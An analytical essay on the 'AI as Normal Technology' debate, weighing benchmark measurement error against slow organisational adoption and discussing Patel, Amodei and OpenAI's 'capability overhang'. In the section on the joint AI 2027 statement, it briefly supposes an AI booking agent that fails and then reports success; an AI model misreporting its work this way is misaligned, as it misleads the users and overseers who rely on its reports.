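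In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming. The language model is the invention, and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use it to make simple apps for themselves. The last stage, which he calls adaptation, would bring extreme personalisation.

Each stage has its own speed limit, and the stages affect each other. In *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, Steve Newman explains that later stages need the results of earlier ones, while earlier stages need lessons that come only from use. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that users change their habits slowly but predictably, whereas reforms that need many parties to agree are much less certain. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

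### Which claims are about tests and which are about organisations

Most of the essay's claims about speed fit one explanation, but two of them fit both.

| Claim | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Exams reward memorised knowledge more than practical skill | Measurement error |
| Coding tests leave out much of real software engineering | Measurement error |
| People need time to change their habits and workflows | Diffusion lag |
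| Firms and laws may have to change before AI pays off | Diffusion lag |
| AI can do a task long before it can do it reliably | Both |
| Safety concerns slow AI's spread in high-stakes work | Both |

The guide gives a good example of lag. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. GPT-5 then came with a switch that chose the model automatically, and use rose dramatically. Unreliability can't easily explain the earlier figure, since the thinking models were already available to try. But the switch raised use without users having to decide anything, so the rise doesn't show that they found the models more useful.

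The claim about safety is harder to classify. In earlier research, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour, such as how likely someone is to commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as diffusion lagging behind innovation, but a major reason they give is that testers can't anticipate all the conditions in which a complex model will be used. If an agency delays adopting a model because it can't trust the test score, the weakness of the test is part of the reason adoption is slow.

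"AI as Normal Technology" uses the term "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between being able to do a task and doing it dependably, and lists it among the limits on how fast developers can turn methods into products. Narayanan's slides list it next to construct validity, as a reason why testing a model doesn't reveal whether a product is useful. The gap contributes to both benchmark error and slow adoption, because a score that ignores reliability is misleading and an unreliable product spreads slowly. When Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability, they found that it had lagged behind accuracy. A May 2026 talk given from the essay's perspective, listed by SUpost (2026), also tied reliability to both explanations by counting it among the "diffusion-relevant technical properties".

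### Why a forecast of decades needs both explanations

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the usefulness gap to take longer to close than it would if misleading tests or slow organisations were the only problem. They think AI has to improve through use in the real world, so each round of improvement has to wait for a round of adoption. If the tests were the only problem, better models could close the gap as soon as they came out. Firms that were merely slow to adopt AI would need to reorganise once, around a technology that already worked.

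Suppose an office needs an AI that succeeds at 95% of its tasks. A benchmark implies that the current AI would succeed at 90%, but it succeeds at only 60%. Each round of use gives the developer enough feedback to halve the failure rate. If the benchmark were right, one round would be enough, because it would reduce failures from 10% to 5%. But the office needs three rounds, which reduce failures from 40% to 20%, then 10%, then 5%.

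| | Each round takes 3 months | Each round takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Wait implied by the benchmark | 3 months | 2 years |
| Actual wait | 9 months | 6 years |

The benchmark's error hides two rounds of improvement, which add six months to the wait if adoption is quick and four years if it is slow. Measurement error therefore doesn't account for a fixed share of the delay, for the same reason it didn't account for a fixed share of the gap at the invented firm.

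Developers can also improve a model without waiting for users, especially in work such as programming, where software can check the results. The more they can do this, the weaker the case that AI's impact will take decades.

### Which conclusions would survive

If benchmarks accurately measured how well AI systems do real work, the systems would be no better, but much of the usefulness gap might disappear because people would expect less of them. Firms would still have to change their procedures, and legislators their laws. But accurate benchmarks would also shorten the lag by speeding up some adoption, because users could see in advance where AI works. A hospital, for example, could tell a good alarm from a bad one before using either on patients.

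Scores that overstate what AI systems can do could also become accurate if the systems improved enough. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds however much progress in AI methods speeds up, because use would still spread slowly. That is plausible for a hospital, but less so for a customer who can replace a freelancer with a reliable AI and change nothing else. The essay mentions substantial job losses among copywriters and translators.

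If organisations adapted quickly instead, the argument about the bar exam would not change. Firms would adopt unreliable tools sooner and make more mistakes with them. But developers would also get feedback sooner, so reliability would probably improve faster. The forecast that change will take decades would then hold mainly where society limits experiments, as in drug testing.

Some of the gap could remain even if tests were accurate and organisations adopted AI quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that competition in fields such as law can cancel out the gains from AI. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, neither client is better off.

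Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusions about misuse depend on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, not on slow diffusion. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their economic argument but is much more worried about the risks (*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, 2026). *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, points out that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption.

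### Could any evidence count against it?

An account with two explanations can be hard to refute. It can explain a low score by saying the AI isn't capable enough yet, and a high score with little practical benefit by saying that either the test was misleading or users are slow to adopt the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in their guide that many readers find the thesis "almost tautological". They also say neither the disappointing release of GPT-5 nor a breakthrough tomorrow should change anyone's mind about it.

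"AI as Normal Technology" claims to forecast AI's effects, not its capabilities, so a breakthrough wouldn't refute it, but a sudden transformation of the economy would. This is a fair defence, but a forecast about decades takes decades to confirm, so narrower predictions are more useful.

*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, describes these predictions as already false or soon to be. It also objects to the essay's claim that AI can't usefully be called more intelligent than people who use AI. Any improvement in AI also improves those people's results, so on this definition AI could never count as more intelligent than they are.

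A commenter in the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. No model met the standard for employees in Epoch's office test this autumn, but a personal assistant's work could be easier than the work in that test.

*Grounded Scaling* (2026) proposes a statistical test. It predicts that AI agents will improve sharply once the systems they work in can check results well enough, and promises to retract this claim if success rates rise smoothly instead, which it takes to be what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. However, a smooth rise could still be very fast. The team behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people, also expects continuous progress. In the AI Futures Project's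 *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they compare this progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

A better test would say in advance which explanation applies. Suppose independent trials with real bookings showed that an AI was as reliable as a human travel agent. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations adopt slowly, most travel firms would still take years to rely on it. If firms switched within months, this would be evidence against slow adoption, and benchmark error could not explain the result. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to provide the first part of such a test by turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard into a system that warns people when agents pass thresholds for transforming a field. They consider these thresholds necessary but not always sufficient for large effects, and accept that reaching them would test their claims about non-technical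 barriers more severely.

### Are past technologies a good guide?

Scott Alexander and the rest of the AI 2027 team argue that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, but that the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its staff, whereas a doctor can simply ask a chatbot for advice. The team cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

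Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that such figures don't show what people use AI for. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but this included using it to transcribe their notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The surveys behind the 76% and the 12% probably measured different things, both are now old, and neither shows how much patients benefited.

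The essay also relies on hours of use, and the AI Futures Project team has a good objection to that. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it has changed how they shop. The usefulness gap is about value, which can be high even when use is brief.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests comparing AI instead with technologies such as search engines, social media and smartphones, which took off within years. It adds that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of this, since they also attribute delay to institutions. They distinguish giving people access to a technology, which is now almost immediate, from changing how people work, which takes longer. They concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

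The right comparison may depend on the use. Asking for a second opinion could spread as quickly as web search did, while redesigning a hospital's work around AI could take as long as rebuilding factories around electric motors. Newman thinks history favours Narayanan and Kapoor, because personal computers, the internet and smartphones all turned out to be normal in their sense, though he doesn't remember any of them feeling as big as AI. (He isn't a complete outsider, since they reviewed his draft and he gave feedback on their guide.)

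Newman reduces the case in "AI as Normal Technology" to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that no fast path leads to an AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies. The choice is that people will keep supervising AI and won't neglect safety. History can support the prediction, but people could still choose differently this time, especially if competitors gain by taking more risks.

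### Could AI remove the bottlenecks itself?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the argument that future AI could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay its own use. Electricity's history would then be a poor guide to AI's adoption. Supporters of this view also say that present productivity figures are no evidence about such systems, which makes their forecast at least as hard to refute with present evidence as Narayanan and Kapoor's.

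The AI 2027 team argues that long feedback loops come from AI's inefficient use of data, which could improve. It points out that driverless cars took two decades to develop, while some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. In the office example, an AI that learned the same amount from a tenth as much use could cut a six-year wait to about seven months.

But learning quickly doesn't make it easier to prove that a system is safe. A driverless car that learned to drive in twenty hours would still need the hundreds of millions of test miles that RAND calculated. So more efficient learning would help most in work where mistakes do little harm or are easy to see.

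Narayanan and Kapoor mainly reply that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. This works well for clinical trials and licensing laws, but less well for jobs such as connecting a firm's records, which AI might do itself. They acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself (recursive self-improvement). Narayanan (2026) likewise says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that their framework is correct "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity.

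The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, but better. The answer may settle whether any jobs will be left, but not how soon they would disappear. Even an AI that could do every job would need permission from the people who run firms and write laws.

### What the authors of AI 2027 agree with

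In November 2025, the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agree that by 2027 or 2028 AI may match or beat experts on nearly all the benchmarks then in use, but that by the end of 2029 it may still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably on an ordinary website. The first forecast looks about right so far. The statement names ARC-AGI-3 as a test that AI might master, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% on it in one of two set-ups.

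They can hold both views because AI makes many kinds of rare, unusual errors. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient flight but wouldn't book one to London by mistake. An AI might get lost on the website, fail to book anything and then report success. It could do well on average but far worse than any person in the worst case. Both sides expect AI to be useful where people can check its work, but say it may still be unfit in 2029 for work that demands very high reliability.

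Both sides also use the two explanations. They expect industries to hand tasks over to AI slowly, as each industry becomes convinced that AI is reliable enough and builds the infrastructure and workflows it needs. They expect this to continue until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if developers built and deployed such a system within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

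The two sides disagree about the size of the problem. The AI 2027 team thinks some benchmarks are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. It expects that developers will plausibly fix the strange errors within five years, and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take much longer. According to the Asterisk statement, some participants spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. If there are none, the next few years may not show which side is right.

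One of their shared forecasts, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, already looks wrong. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites an OpenAI model that has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Unlike most office work, though, a mathematical proof can be checked step by step.

### The position in November 2026

That difference is central to the latest version of the argument. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they say the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will.

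"AI as Normal Technology" treats bottlenecks as something to study and reduce. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years, so the paper examines how regulators could make testing faster.

Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence for the chasm includes an experiment described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The original researchers reviewed both sets of results and rejected them. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. When feedback was negative, they added caveats instead of changing direction.

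Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were judging. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that their well-known views could have influenced the work, so they recruited some collaborators who don't share them. (Newman was one of the paper's 24 authors.)

It is also hard to judge how well agents perform open-ended tasks from a developer's account. Google announced in May 2026 that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that the prompt was thousands of lines long. Google had not released the code, so outsiders couldn't check whether the agents had copied existing systems. Rabanser and colleagues still take the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without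 getting stuck.

The new position relies somewhat less on measurement error and more on lag. The 2025 essay used driverless cars to show how long a system takes to become reliable, while the 2026 article uses them as an example of people resisting a technology that is safer than human drivers. The essay also called AI's effect on real software engineering apparently modest, whereas Narayanan's 2026 talk describes AI's abilities in that field as advancing very rapidly. As AI becomes reliable at a task, it becomes harder to attribute low use to misleading tests.

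Measurement error still matters for open-ended work. If scores on verifiable tasks keep rising while open-ended work improves more slowly, the scores will become a more misleading guide to whole jobs. Suppose verifiable tasks take up half the time in a research project and AI makes them 100 times faster. The whole project gets only about twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. A forecaster who looked only at the verifiable tasks would greatly overestimate the speedup, even if every laboratory adopted the AI immediately.

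Some of the gap may also come from how people set up the agents. In the research experiment, both agents left more than half of their budget for AI calls unspent, despite instructions to use it. If a better scaffold fixed that, as Claude Code fixed many of the failures on CORE-Bench, part of what looks like a limit of AI in open-ended work would be a missing complementary investment.

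## The argument over whether slow diffusion is an excuse

Narayanan and Kapoor blame both misleading tests and slow adoption, but others think slow adoption is mostly an excuse. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) calls the slow-adoption explanation "cope", slang for a comforting story people tell themselves. He argues that AI has had little economic effect outside programming because the models still can't do most of what workers do.

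### Why a human-like AI should spread quickly

Patel compares adopting AI with hiring. Firms hire people all the time, even though employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive. An AI as capable as a person would be easier to take on. It could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes and learn what other copies of it already knew. A firm that had vetted one copy could start as many more as it liked. Patel argues that firms would be willing to spend trillions of dollars a year on such an AI if it existed.

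Patel also quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who disputes the claim that new technologies take a long time to integrate into the economy. Byrnes argues that skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants integrate immediately, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be able to do whatever they do. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Byrnes (2025) defines AGI as a system that can do the kinds of things ambitious adults do, such as founding companies and learning new skills, and says it doesn't exist yet, so his argument is a forecast about future AI. Patel applies the comparison to today's AI, arguing that it isn't AGI because AGI would spread quickly and today's AI hasn't.

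Patel thinks AI lacks the ability to learn on the job. At a dinner he attended, a biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thinks this misses the point, because somebody would have to train another model for the next small task in the next laboratory, while a person can learn each one from a few comments.

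A laboratory is right not to train a model for its own use if the training costs $20,000 and would save only $5,000 of the biologist's time. It could still look like a slow adopter, because such training is a complementary investment. The training would be worthwhile if it cost less than $5,000, and an AI that learned from comments wouldn't need it.

### What slow uptake proves

If AGI would spread quickly, slow uptake shows that AI isn't yet a full substitute for a worker, but friction could still be large. Suppose an employee works 40 hours a week, AI could reliably do 24 hours of that work, and her firm uses it for four. The firm can't replace her, because AI can't do the other 16 hours. But she is still doing 20 hours of work that AI could do, and the comparison with hiring doesn't explain why.

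An AI that can do only part of a job may even be slower to adopt than one that can do all of it. A firm can hand a whole job to a new employee, but if it buys an AI that can do 60% of the job, it has to find out which 60%, connect the AI to its records and arrange for somebody to check the results. Some of the lag therefore exists only because the AI can't do the rest of the job, and better models would remove it.

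Firms also already have contracts, managers and liability rules designed for people. A new employee signs a standard contract and joins a team whose manager has supervised similar employees. A firm that uses AI may have to work out who approves the AI's actions and who is responsible for its mistakes. Byrnes's immigrants benefit from the existing arrangements, but some still have to wait before they can work. A surgeon who moves abroad may need to pass new exams before she can operate, even though her skills haven't changed.

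Copying a vetted AI saves the cost of interviewing many applicants, but the copies share the same weaknesses. If one of a firm's 100 accountants gets a tax rule wrong, about 1% of clients get bad advice, but if 100 copies of a model get it wrong, all of the clients might. A firm could therefore reasonably take longer to vet the model than to vet any one accountant.

### The same product in a start-up and a large company

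Patel put his argument to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei replied that diffusion is "very real" and doesn't come only from the models' limitations. He described two fast exponentials, one in the models' capabilities and a second, following the first, in their spread through the economy. He expects AI to spread much faster than any previous technology, "but not infinitely fast".

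His best evidence is Claude Code. A developer can install it and use it immediately, yet start-ups adopt it many months before a large food company does. At the large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and executives may have to justify spending $50 million and then plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. Start-ups and large companies can buy the same product, so differences between AI models can't explain the delay.

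However, the comparison is between companies that do different work. A start-up mostly writes new code, while a food company may have decades-old systems that, like the projects in METR's trial, are full of unwritten rules. A bug in a new app with few users also does less harm than one that stops deliveries. Amodei told Patel there was "no reason" for a developer at a large enterprise to adopt the product more slowly, but both of these differences could be reasons.

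They could produce the whole delay. Suppose both companies have 60-minute tasks and a model with a reliability of 0.8. The start-up needs 10 minutes to check the model's work, and the food company needs 50 because a mistake would be more expensive there. By the earlier formula, using AI takes the start-up 22 minutes per task on average and the food company 62, so only the start-up adopts it. Six months later, an update raises reliability to 0.9. The food company's average falls to 56 minutes, and it adopts the product. An outsider would see the pattern Amodei describes, even if the food company's lawyers had approved the product on the first day.

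Approval processes take time, but how much time depends partly on the product. Amodei says many enterprises like Claude Code so much that they take shortcuts in their usual purchasing process, and that they moved more slowly when Anthropic sold them only the API. If a better product gets through the same legal department faster, part of the delay depends on how useful the company expects the product to be.

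A better comparison would use similar teams within one large company. Suppose the company's lawyers happen to approve Claude Code in one country six months before another. The approval process was holding back useful work if developers in the second country start using it heavily as soon as they can and save as much time as the first group did, but not if they try it and give up.

### What revenue can show

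Both men also use AI companies' revenue as evidence, but they draw different conclusions from it. Patel points out that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and says AI companies' revenue is about 10,000 times lower. He says this is because the models are "nowhere near as capable" as those workers.

But revenue depends on price as well as on how much work AI does. Amodei put Anthropic's annualised revenue at the start of 2026 at about $10 billion, and Patel put human wages at more than $50 trillion. An AI company could earn $10 billion by doing 0.02% of $50 trillion worth of work at human wages, or by doing 1% of it at a fiftieth of the price. The second is quite possible, because AI companies compete fiercely and Patel himself expects that to continue. Neither calculation can be used to work out how much more work AI could do if firms used it fully.

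Amodei instead emphasises growth. Anthropic's revenue grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. This shows that adoption can be very fast, but a single revenue curve isn't enough to tell his two exponentials apart. Revenue would grow tenfold if the number of customers doubled and each spent five times as much, or if the number grew fivefold and each spent twice as much. Customers might spend more because the model got better or because their employees learned to use it.

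The growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 and probably picked up again in the fourth, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock-market filing. Amodei had guessed in February that it would slow this year. The slowdown doesn't settle the argument either, since customers might have run out of tasks that AI does well, or the next group of customers might just be slower to sign up.

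Amodei takes lag seriously in his spending plans. Data centres take a year or two to build, and he said Anthropic could go bankrupt if it bought $1 trillion of computing a year and the revenue came a year late. He was fairly confident that AI would reach the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, but less certain how soon trillions of dollars in revenue would follow. He thought it could take one or two years, or even five, although he was sceptical that it would take five.

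Patel replied that such an AI wouldn't have to wait for slow customers, because it could start its own company if JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want to use it. This is a good argument about a full substitute, which could bypass many of the firms that cause the lag. It doesn't apply to a partial substitute, which still needs an organisation to do the rest of the work. And even a company run by such an AI would have to put new drugs through clinical trials, which Amodei expects to get faster but not instant.

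### Doing the task, doing the job and being used

Patel and Amodei agree about more than the word "cope" suggests. Patel accepted that diffusion could cause a slight slowdown. He objected to the claim that AI would basically be at AGI if it weren't for diffusion, and Amodei answered, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI." So both accept the conclusion that Patel's argument supports best, which is that AI is not basically at AGI.

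Amodei also called computer use one of the things "actually blocking deployment". To do a job such as video editing, an AI has to operate ordinary software through a screen. Scores on OSWorld, a test of this skill, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months, but Amodei said that computer use "has to pass a point of reliability". That is close to Patel's explanation that firms aren't using AI more widely because it isn't good enough yet.

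Patel and Amodei disagree about whether AI also needs to learn on the job. Patel said AI did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking the best clips from a transcript, and that he couldn't coach it to improve as he could a human editor. Amodei thinks models may learn enough by reading. Coding agents, for example, can read a codebase that a new employee might need six months to understand. Patel replied that programming is unusual in that so much of its knowledge is written down. If he is right, writing down more of what his editors know might make the same model more useful. Some of what he calls a missing capability would then be a missing complementary investment.

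Some of the remaining disagreement comes from people switching between three claims: that AI can do a task, that it can do a job, and that people are using it.

| Argument | What the evidence is about | What the conclusion is about |
|---|---|---|
| Patel: AI companies earn little, so their models are far less capable than workers | Use | Doing the job |
| Amodei: AI will be able to edit videos, partly because it is getting better at using computers | Doing tasks | Doing the job |
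| Amodei: large firms adopt a coding tool slowly, so even AGI would take time to spread | Use of a tool | Use of a full substitute |

Each of these conclusions could be true, but it needs another premise. In the second row, for example, an AI that can operate editing software might still not know what Patel's audience likes.

Amodei draws this distinction when he discusses programming. He had predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code, and he says this has happened at Anthropic and some other companies. He calls it a very weak criterion, far from doing 90% of a software engineer's work, let alone reducing the demand for engineers by 90%. He estimated that coding models were speeding up progress by only about 15 to 20% overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier, so the 90% figure would greatly overstate their usefulness.

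### Patel's change of forecast

By November 2026, Patel expected much faster progress, predicting in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said that this was most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because of AI's success in mathematics. Like mathematics, AI research has many results that are easy to check, so he expects AI to automate it soon. In December 2025, he had found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic learning abilities could work out how to build AGI.

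Patel still attributes the present usefulness gap to the learning abilities that models lack, which he says impair their productivity (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). His example is GPT-6, which can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor". Under his new forecast, his argument about hiring might be tested within a few years. If AI becomes as good as the best experts in every field and most firms still take five years to use it, friction was much larger than he thought.

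### Failures excused as lag, and delays read as incapacity

The habit Patel complains about is easy to find in the business press. Veldran (2026), in *The gap between AI potential and AI reality Is a leadership problem*, blames disappointing returns on "leadership failures, not technology". Gordon (2026), in *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution*, reports that almost 90% of companies use AI but only 6% see results, and concludes, "The problem is the org chart."

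Factories with electric motors got most of their gains only after they reorganised, and the same might be true of companies using AI. But the same two figures would also fit an AI that isn't reliable enough for most of what these companies do. To show that organisation is the problem, researchers would have to find out whether the successful 6% had reorganised, and whether other companies gained when they reorganised in the same way.

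Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, makes the narrower claim that, according to executives, businesses are spending billions of dollars to give workers AI tools, but most companies haven't worked out what to do next. This suggests that access is no longer the main obstacle. The article's summary identifies the obstacle as "humans", but the executives' account doesn't show whether there are good uses that the companies have yet to find.

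People make the opposite mistake when they treat every delay as evidence that AI can't do the work. Patel's argument from revenue comes close to this. So does an objection from a reader of his who uses AI at work every day and said Patel's account of rapid progress was "not what I am seeing at all". Patel largely agreed that current models are worse than people at almost everything. But what one person sees at work also depends on which model the employer provides, what data the model can access and what the job involves. In an office with an old model that can't access the firm's records, AI might look equally useless whether the newest models were excellent or mediocre.

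### "Capability overhang"

Companies that sell AI call unused ability the "capability overhang", and OpenAI published three definitions of it in the same month. *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. This is close to the usefulness gap, except that it takes for granted what the systems can do. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what the tools can do and how typical users use them. In *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), Osborne, who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, describes it as a gap between people who take advantage of the tools and everybody else.

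To measure the overhang, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model generates while working out an answer. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. This compares users with one another, so it doesn't measure how far any of them are from what AI can do. Nor does it show that the median user is missing out, since they may have less use for reasoning.

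OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its report that token counts don't measure the true limit of what AI can do, but says that two benchmarks, GDPval and FrontierMath, do. This assumes that the benchmarks have no measurement error. The report also uses GDPval as evidence that AI can "reliably" do a meaningful share of knowledge workers' common tasks, because GPT-5.2 reached expert level on about 70% of the benchmark's tasks. As with the steady and erratic agents, an average of 70% doesn't show whether the model would succeed on the same tasks again.

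The token figure also sounded more impressive as OpenAI repeated it. OpenAI calls the tokens "thinking capabilities" in the report and "thinking power" in its essay on self-empowerment. Fortune (2026) quotes Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, as writing that frontier users use seven times the "amount of intelligence" that the average user does. Making a model think for longer may produce a better answer, but the token count doesn't measure how much better the answer is or what it is worth.

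Other OpenAI figures are better evidence of lag. Among people who use the enterprise version of ChatGPT each month, 19% have never tried its data analysis, 14% its reasoning and 12% its search. These people can't have given up on the features after finding them unreliable, although some may have no need for them.

OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But the workers chose which features to use, and METR's programmers thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. OpenAI could instead randomly select some of the people who have never used the data analysis feature, teach them to use it, and compare their work with that of the rest of that group three months later.
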